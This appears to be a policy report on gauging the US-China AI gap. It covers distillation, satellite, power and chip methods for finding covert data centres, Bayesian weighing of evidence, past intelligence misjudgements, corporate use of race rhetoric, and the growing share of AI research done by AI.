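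Release policy can change the estimated gap between American and Chinese models by months. If an American company holds a model back for three months before release and a Chinese company holds its own back for one, a public gap of three months means a real gap of five. A joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House China committee rejects the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. It cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is still a gap of about five months, and a method that counts only public models would leave out Mythos Preview. The standards agency NIST compared Z.ai's model only with other open-weight models, so its ranking can't be used to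 estimate the gap with the American frontier.

### Distillation

China's models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from its chips. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a sevenfold advantage takes about 17 months to build, but most measures put Chinese models only three to seven months behind American ones. The comparison is crude because neither country's chips belong to a single laboratory. Published research and efficient engineering explain part of the difference, and American officials attribute much of it to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

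To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions, keeps the answers, often with the reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs far less than discovering by trial and error which lines of reasoning succeed. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The House Committee on Homeland Security's joint report concludes that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". It cites federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs.

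That is good reason to believe that the copying happened, but proof that a company collected answers does not show how much they contributed to its progress. A proper test would train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best counterexample. It scored 79.8 percent on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, the first leading reasoning model. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, and DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it used instead. Distillation also does not replace the expensive early training that gives a model its general knowledge. If access to American models were essential, Chinese models should fall behind when American companies block the accounts. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released two months after the advisory, was 64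 days behind, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. This is weak evidence, because Moonshot may have collected what it needed earlier.

The lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks is probably a better guide to what Chinese laboratories could do alone than the lag of 3 or 4 months on public indexes. Some of the difference comes from tuning models for well-known tests, which does not depend on the outputs of American models. Distillation, which means training on those outputs, may therefore make Chinese laboratories look several months more capable than they are, but the evidence does not support the view that it accounts for most of their progress.

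Where a model's skill came from hardly matters to an official worried about hacking this year, but it matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion. If a company kept its best models for its own research, rivals could not distil them and would have to continue with their own chips and methods.

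## Looking for a hidden programme

Chip counts and released models are of limited help in finding a covert programme. A state could build a secret data centre or do secret work in a publicly known one. Most of the public debate is about the first option, though the second is harder to detect.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ten methods and assess whether each could detect an unauthorised data centre, unauthorised training or both. A government can use five of them without the consent of the state it is monitoring: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require access for inspectors, and two require special features in the chips.

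*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates the search for hidden data centres from checks on what known ones are doing. It describes six layers of verification. Three monitor the chips, through built-in security features, network taps or sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement. The chip-based layers could give the best evidence about a known data centre, but they need the owner's cooperation, and much of the technology does not exist yet. For now, an official who suspects a rival of hiding a programme has to rely on images, records and people.

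### Satellite images

The most detailed public test of satellite images is the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A trained imagery analyst compared ordinary satellite photographs of two sites at known locations with company announcements, permits and utility records.

The first site was a 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. This seems to have been premature, unless the company meant something else by "steel structures", because an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations and the steelwork was still nearing completion in August.

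At the second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the analyst identified substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment. One substation looked about as big as a neighbouring one listed at 150 megawatts, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity. This was broadly right, since the local utility planned to supply another 150 megawatts there, though the neighbouring substation was actually providing 142. Estimates for the whole site were much rougher. Epoch AI's method, which estimates power from the number and type of cooling units, gave 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with an expected capacity of 300. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that range equals about 140,000 to 360,000 chips. This is precise enough to tell a frontier-scale site from a university cluster, but not to rank two sites of similar size.

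Photographs taken from an aeroplane also showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus in spring 2025, when xAI had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after complaints. Analysts can therefore find undeclared equipment in images when they know where to look and can compare the images with a permit.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that such images are good for tracking construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. They cannot show the chips, and a finished building changes little from month to month. Epoch AI often starts with the name of a town or county and searches there for cleared land or a company's usual style of building. For a covert site, there might be no place name to start from.

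Thermal images may help, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. SatVu expects that a future group of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. The company sells these images, so its expectations need independent testing. A hot building could also be a steelworks or a cryptocurrency mine.

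How well satellites can find a data centre depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the visible signs fade as a data centre gets smaller.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
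| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

A 10-megawatt AI site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them on such a small building is suspicious. But the 10-megawatt detection limit comes from one experiment in which a classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to set the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than public researchers.

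### Power, permits and chips

A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that monitoring power grids and off-grid generators could therefore reveal large AI data centres. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run constantly, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States have a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Power records can narrow a search, but investigators need other evidence to identify the user. A rival's utilities are also unlikely to share those records.

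Permits are most useful in open countries, but even there they are incomplete. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that American states and towns publish different amounts of construction information. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The project looked mainly for very large American sites, so the other 85 percent was not necessarily secret. A site's absence from such a map is therefore almost no evidence against its existence, especially if the site would be in China.

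Chip auditors add up the AI chips that factories have made, subtract those with known owners, and ask where the rest went. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

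The limit is less secure than it looks, because a state could take chips from its own companies for a secret project without changing their recorded owner. A physical inspection would be better evidence than an ownership record. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, which initially failed to find about 50,000 chips, shows that an inspection can add a lot to the records, though its result can remain in dispute for a long time. Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks the buyers and users of American defence exports before and after shipment.

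### People who know

A large AGI programme needs experienced researchers, and their careers are often public. CSET found from open sources that BIGAI, the Beijing institute, had recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities. An analyst would have good reason to look at a city if many well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved there, but a single scientist who stops publishing may just have joined a company.

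A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, suggests watching a few hundred key people. Its author guesses that without the top 500, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate. The post assumes that people still do most AI research and says that detection would be harder if AI did it. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so this method is probably becoming less useful.

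Whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose, which photographs cannot show. Rewards can encourage them to come forward. The American securities regulator's whistleblower programme paid $83 million to three insiders who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and nearly ready to use for AI, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in a project and how loyal they are. An employee in an authoritarian state may also have no safe way to contact a foreign authority.

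Spies can supply similar information. Soviet agents famously reported from inside the Manhattan Project, despite its heavy security. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* considers this history similar in many ways to the situations that advanced AI might create.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, describes the difficulties of gathering intelligence from human sources today. Mulligan worries that case officers will not recognise a valuable technical remark when they hear one, and recommends basic AI training for all of them. Informants can now use language models to invent plausible secrets and false documents to support them, while AI-assisted surveillance makes real informants harder to meet. But some AI researchers are afraid of what they are building, and Mulligan thinks an appeal to safety may persuade them to inform when money or patriotism would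 not.

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, can cover AI developers, data centres and chip producers. It might pick up an order for equipment or a discussion of a training run. Outsiders can hardly assess how well it works, because agencies keep their successes and failures secret. For the same reason, an official who receives a signals intelligence report should ask whether it rests on an intercepted conversation or on an analyst's inference from one.

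### What a search that finds nothing proves

As an example, suppose an analyst believes there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a large covert site. This starting probability is called the prior. The analyst orders a search that would find such a site 90 percent of the time, and the search finds nothing.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rivals in the same position have a covert site, and the search finds 45 of them. Of the 955 rivals where the search finds nothing, five still have a site, so the chance that any one of these rivals has one is about 0.5 percent. If the search found only half of the sites, 25 of the 975 rivals where it found nothing would have one, or about 2.6 percent.

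The same calculation has a shorter form:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the first search, finding nothing has a probability of 10 percent if the site exists and 100 percent if it doesn't, so the ratio is 0.1, and the odds that the site exists fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 190. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however striking the evidence looks.

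The table gives the probability that remains after a search finds nothing.

| Prior | Search would find 10% of such sites | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

These results assume that the search never raises a false alarm and that it covered everywhere the site could be. The detection rate must also apply to deliberately hidden sites of the size being sought. A satellite search that finds nearly every ordinary 100-megawatt data centre may find far fewer hidden ones of that size, and almost no 1-megawatt ones.

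A second search helps only if it could find a programme that the first one missed. Suppose two independent searches each have a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden programme if it exists. If both find nothing, an initial 5 percent probability that the programme exists falls to about 1.3 percent. Two teams studying the same photographs would lower the probability much less, because they would tend to miss the same things.

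False alarms matter most when a search finds something. If the search that detects 90 percent of hidden programmes also wrongly flags a tenth of rivals that have none, a positive result raises the probability of a hidden programme from 5 percent to only about 32 percent. That would justify a closer look but would be a poor basis for sanctions or an emergency programme at home.

Nobody has published a reliable detection rate for covert AI sites. The closest available record comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found that an early international inspection system, designed mainly for declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Those states all either abandoned their weapon programmes or had them exposed before they produced a bomb. Later, stronger arms control systems have no known major failures. Any undiscovered violation would be missing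 from this record, so it probably somewhat overstates how well detection worked.

### The military complex outside Beijing

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests that a huge construction site near Beijing might hide an AGI data centre. Asia Times, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that the site covers about 1,500 acres some 30 kilometres southwest of the city and that work began in mid-2024. Satellite images showed at least 100 cranes, and guards turned reporters away. Military experts expect the site to contain fortified bunkers for China's leaders.

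Webster argues that a data centre would fit easily on the site, that a nearby lake could help cool it, and that a military complex would explain the security. He also points to signs of underground construction. But he acknowledges that his review, which he calls preliminary and non-specialist, found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities". ChatGPT generated the article's picture of excavators at the site, so it is not evidence either.

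A command centre would also be big, secret and partly underground. China's state television reported in 2017 that the army already had a headquarters 100 metres below ground in the same part of Beijing. A researcher in Taipei thinks the complex looks more like offices or a training base than a bunker. Its size, secrecy and underground construction are therefore about as likely without a data centre as with one. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that methods for sensing underground work may not, on their own, distinguish a data centre from other construction.

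The probabilities below are rough judgements, not measurements. They compare a military complex that hides an AGI data centre with one that does not.

| Evidence | If it hides an AGI data centre | If it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large site | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Guards and secrecy | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| Underground work | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Power supply of several hundred megawatts | 70% | 5% | 14 |
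| Deliveries of tens of thousands of AI chips | 30% | 1% | 30 |

The first three pieces of evidence are public, while the other two are examples of what an analyst would hope to find. The prior for this site must be lower than the prior for a covert site anywhere in China, because there are many other places to put one. With a fairly generous prior of 1 percent, the three public features raise the probability to about 1.1 percent. If Webster's review had a 30 percent chance of spotting a data centre, its failure to do so lowers the figure to about 0.8 percent, which means his article barely changes the initial estimate.

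Webster adds that the Communist Party would conceal evidence of a covert programme. That would make the lack of evidence a weak argument against his claim, but not an argument for it.

Discovering a power supply of several hundred megawatts would be much stronger evidence, raising the probability from 1 percent to about 12 percent. Also confirming chip deliveries would raise it to about 81 percent, provided that the two reports came from independent sources. Steady heat from a large cooling plant would add less than the chip deliveries, because the heat and the power supply are signs of the same electricity use. A few server rooms would be very weak evidence, since any modern command centre has them.

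Military purchasing records are another place to look. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that the army's published requests for equipment were strikingly explicit, even about sensitive technology. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) cited a researcher who had analysed several hundred such tenders over six months, though Reuters could not verify all of them. A request for AI servers and liquid cooling at this address would be strong evidence of a hidden programme, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence against it, because the army need not advertise its most secret purchases.

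Other possible signs are AI engineers moving to jobs at the complex, or a source with real access to it. Until such evidence appears, an official has no reason to give this site more attention than other large military projects.

### Whether a frontier-scale programme could stay hidden

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post, a large covert project would be very hard to conceal if countries agreed to halt superintelligence research and let inspectors track chips. Its author guesses that chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 H100s might still escape the inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

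The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, is more worried about chips that a state sets aside before an agreement begins. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, it estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. The group's median estimate of 1.5 million applies to a future world with far more chips, and does not account for the chance that someone later detects the project. The group stresses that it is very uncertain.

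These estimates differ less than the tone of the debate suggests. Even 500,000 H100 equivalents would be less than a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A programme as large as a leading company's would therefore be very hard to hide, but one with 100,000 chips might not be. In 100 days, that smaller programme could do about as much training as went into the largest models of mid-2025. The more optimistic estimates depend on inspections that no government has agreed to.

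People disagree more about whether a smaller programme would matter. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter expects researchers to find a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. But it adds that developers often have to test a promising idea at a much larger scale before relying on it.

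DeepSeek's V3 supports both sides. Its final training run used 2,048 chips, which would draw about 3 megawatts, so a site well below the size that satellites reliably detect can produce an important model. But that run was only part of the work behind V3. A secret programme could avoid some of the other work by starting from one of today's open-weight models, which makes small sites more worrying than they were in 2024.

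Webster expects an AGI programme to need one enormous campus, because communication between distant sites slows training. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to spread training across many data centres with little loss. They chose this assumption so that their proposals would work even in bad conditions, not as a forecast. If it proves correct, a search for one enormous campus could fail completely. But more sites would mean more staff and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the programme.

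A search for buildings would miss secret work inside a known company. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it plausible that a company would want to hide rapidly self-improving AI. It also lists the objections that foreign spies would probably find out, and that the risk of leaks grows with the importance of the discovery and the number of people who know. Those objections are reasonable, but they depend on people discovering or leaking the secret. Harack and colleagues think methods that need no cooperation from a rival can reveal only the broad outline of its activity, such as its investment in compute and power. When OpenAI cut back work on its most capable model in August 2026, total chip use hardly changed. If a rival company secretly moved chips to work on its most capable model, a government would need an insider, intercepted messages or the company's own records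 to find out.

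## How past assessments of rival programmes went wrong

Governments have prepared for rival programmes that were failing or barely existed, and have been surprised by others that succeeded early. Their analysts usually had some good evidence but read too much into it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI. Programmers would give the machine facts and rules, and many processors working at once would derive conclusions from them. The ministry wanted the machine to perform 100 million to 1 billion of these logical steps per second, when an ordinary workstation could perform about 100,000.

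Many people in the United States and Britain concluded that Japan was about to dominate computing. They based this on the plan itself and on the ministry's record of helping Japanese firms succeed in steel, cars and memory chips. But in those industries the firms had mostly improved existing products, whereas nobody knew whether logic programs could produce general intelligence.

The project produced five prototype computers, many papers and a generation of trained researchers, but it failed commercially. Ordinary workstations soon became faster than its specialised hardware. The project was also much smaller than its reputation suggested, spending about ¥57 billion ($320 million) in total, less than a quarter of IBM's research budget for 1982 alone.

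The American response to the Japanese project cost about three times as much as the project itself. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 trying to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like people. It missed that goal, and a new manager cut its AI funding sharply in 1987. Some of the American spending was useful. DART, a logistics planning tool introduced in 1991, reportedly saved the Pentagon more in four years than its research agency had spent on AI in thirty. The United States could have funded such research without a scare over Japan, though Congress might have been less willing. Britain declined an invitation to join the Japanese project and ran its own Alvey Programme from 1984 to 1990.

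### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), compares the forecasts of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The table also includes the revised estimate of September 1961.

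| Middle of | Intelligence agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Intelligence agencies, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (that September) | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | No figure | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

Nearly all the good evidence on Soviet missiles was about testing. American analysts could follow flights from the Soviet test range, but in early 1960 they could not confirm a single operational launch site outside it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles, and a CIA paper that June treated this as fact.

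The Soviet Union chose to wait for a better design and deployed very few of its first long-range missiles, which were huge and used a fuel that could not stay in the tank for long. American analysts saw the test flights continue and assumed large-scale deployment would follow.

Satellite photographs, available from August 1960, did most to correct the overestimate of Soviet long-range missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, also reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. That September the agencies made a "sharp downward revision", recorded in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961). Their new range for mid-1963 included the true figure. They also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so the missile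 threat was real, but mainly to targets outside the United States.

The mistake gave Air Force generals and their allies in Congress a strong argument against President Eisenhower's defence policy. It also led the United States to lose its best source of photographs. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane whose main targets included suspected missile sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

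### The Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb, which they expected too late. In 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. They admitted they could not determine the project's exact status. Part of their evidence was a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in summer 1947. This was weak evidence for a late date, because a worried dictator can give a project more people and money.

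The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the date US intelligence had considered most probable. One reason was that Soviet spies had stolen atomic secrets from Los Alamos (Ryan and Keeley 2017, *Sputnik and US Intelligence*). A forecast based on how long a country would need to solve each problem alone will give too late a date if the country can copy some of the solutions.

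An American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949 helped to detect the first Soviet nuclear test. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that more than two weeks later, three days before President Truman announced the test, CIA analysts still gave 1953 as the most probable date for it. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) explains that their office had cut itself off from almost the whole defence and foreign policy establishment. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's director told Congress that the error was only a "few months". The figure was that small only because he counted from the earliest possible date instead of the most probable one.

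The surprise was one of the reasons for NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had kept its bomb project secret partly to avoid such a reaction. An accurate forecast would have given the United States time to plan for the end of its nuclear monopoly, though it would not have stopped the Soviet bomb.

### DeepSeek's models

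Network 20/20's *High Stakes in High Tech* (2025) describes how, before January 2025, many people in Washington and on Wall Street thought Chinese AI was years behind. They had some reason to think so, because American export controls had made advanced chips scarce and expensive in China. DeepSeek's R1 then roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was only months old.

The sceptics were right that Chinese laboratories had fewer resources. Chan told Congress that Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, which is more than Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years. But the sceptics wrongly assumed that a laboratory with fewer chips could not come close to the leaders. DeepSeek got more out of its chips through better software and more efficient model designs. Phenomenal World (2025) suggests that the chip restrictions may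 have encouraged Chinese innovation at least as much as they held it back. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips.

Nvidia's shareholders also lost money by overreacting to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published its training cost a month before they panicked, so their shock came more from inattention than from secrecy. Similarly, Ryan and Keeley show that the Eisenhower administration had expected a Soviet satellite by the end of 1957, although Sputnik's launch stunned the public. Public surprise is therefore poor evidence that experts missed something or that a rival has suddenly pulled ahead.

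### Why the estimates were wrong

The mistakes about Soviet missiles and Chinese AI both came partly from assuming that a rival would do things the American way. An American general who had a working missile would have wanted hundreds of them, and American AI companies had come to treat enormous compute as essential. But comparing a rival's programme with one's own can also expose a false claim. CIA analysts asked American contractors what deploying 500 missiles would involve and calculated that the Soviet Union might need up to 500,000 construction workers. They saw no sign of such an effort. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

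Khrushchev's boast and Japan's ten-year plan led foreign analysts to treat intentions as achievements. Companies' target dates for AGI could lead to the same mistake. Analysts can better judge a programme by which steps it has completed, and whether the remaining steps require only engineering or depend on unsolved scientific problems.

Worst-case reasoning can be sensible in planning a defence, but it produces bad forecasts. In 1959 the American defence secretary told Congress that the Soviet Union "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor said that there was no gap, because the estimates now described what the Soviet Union probably intended to do. The Air Force kept to the more alarming view. In September 1961 it still cited the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as evidence of a large missile force, although a country with few missiles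 might also act aggressively as a bluff.

Many of the people making these estimates had a stake in the answer. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, and Parkinson and Potter found that these supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, and these turned out to be closest to the truth. Self-interest may have influenced the Army and Navy too, so a stake in the answer is a reason to check a claim but does not prove it false.

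### How companies have used the China race

American technology companies have often used the fear of losing to China to argue for policies that would benefit them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues documented this in a 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, and one of the four described the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Their examples include:

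- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. An official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
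- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the government's AI Action Plan. It invoked China in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules.
- Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain AI superiority.

Other research found similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Anthropic and Google describing AI as an international competition in their advice on the plan. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes an "AI nationalism" that presents American companies' work as serving the country's values and interests.

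Companies have also used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it. Even if the race is real, an official needs separate evidence about which policy would help.

Transformer concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise think that some people believe in the threat while others may be inflating it. Someone's financial interests often don't show which group they belong to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential 2024 essay urging the United States to beat China to superintelligence, then started a fund that invests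 in chips, energy and data centres. Someone who believed the essay would do this, and so might someone who was exaggerating the threat.

The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, once called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and also funded research groups that influenced the Biden administration's China policy. The lobbying record is good evidence that companies exploit fear of China, but it cannot settle whether China is racing to build AGI. Evidence about China itself does not so far show its leaders doing so.

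### How a false belief can start a race

Suppose one government wrongly believes that another has begun a crash programme. It increases spending, restricts exports and makes its own research secret. The other government sees this and reasonably concludes that it faces a determined rival. If it then starts a crash programme, the first government will think that it was right all along.

Something like this happened on a small scale in the 1980s, when Japan's plan prompted the American and British programmes. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. There are some early signs of harm. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the first line of the American AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had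 made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

Others think the race is already real. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China is behind and would gain by slowing others down while it sped up. It expects China to ignore limits that the United States would obey. If NIPP is right, a government that dismissed the warning could lose its lead by keeping an agreement that China broke.

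Because both mistakes are costly, an official does not need to be sure that a claim is true before acting on it. A simple rule compares the costs with *p*, the probability that the claim is true:

**respond if p is greater than the cost of responding ÷ the loss that responding would prevent if the claim is true**

Suppose ignoring a true warning would cause a loss of 20 units, and responding would prevent all of it. Spending 1 unit on a closer investigation is then worthwhile if the claim is more than about 5 percent likely to be true. Spending 10 units on a crash programme is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true. The harm from any race the programme might provoke should also be counted, which could push that threshold much higher. Better intelligence and stronger security at home are unlikely to provoke anyone, so they make sense even when a claim is probably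 false.

### A checklist for a new claim

1. **Find the original source.** Ten articles that repeat one official's remark are one piece of evidence.
2. **Check who benefits.** If the source wants money, looser rules or a bigger budget, look for confirmation from someone who does not.
3. **Separate plans from results.** Establish whether the rival has announced a system, tested it or put it into wide use.
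4. **Ask whether the figure is a best estimate or a worst case.** Get both, with dates.
5. **List what else should be visible if the claim is true.** Then find out whether anyone has looked, and how likely they were to find it.
6. **Look for shortcuts.** Theft, copying, open-weight models or a more efficient method could bring the date forward.
7. **Consider what the rival wants.** It may have a different goal, or a different way of reaching the same one.
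8. **Match the response to the probability.** Start with steps that are cheap, reversible and unlikely to alarm the rival, and decide in advance what new evidence would justify more.

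## How AI research done by AI could accelerate, step by step

The argument that AI progress could accelerate itself has three steps: AI does a growing share of AI research, this makes AI improve faster, and the improved AI then does still more of the research, so the cycle repeats. The evidence is strongest for the first step and weakest for the last, which I. J. Good assumed in 1965.

Most recent work on the subject is about software, meaning the algorithms, code, data and methods behind an AI system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's lead author is Alan Chan of the research group GovAI, and his co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio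 and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much of the research AI does

AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is more telling. It rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic measured this share itself, and people still did or closely supervised about three-quarters of the work.

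OpenAI has published similar evidence. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI also reported that its agents' output grew at every stage of research between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total.

AI can also complete longer research tasks. In 2023 the best models could complete only tasks that take a person seconds, and now they complete some that take experts hours or days. By METR's measure, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI could finish projects that take people several months.

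This is a long extrapolation from a measure that is reaching its limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

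### Solving problems and choosing them

AI agents do best when they can quickly get a score showing whether an idea has worked. Much AI research suits them because an agent can make a change, run a test and see the result. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have already found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. Another automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference.

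AI models can make little progress on a research task even when it has a clear score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small improvements. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

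People still decide which ideas and results to pursue, so planning makes up only a tiny share of the output of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI also found that its agents needed more human steering as tasks became more complex.

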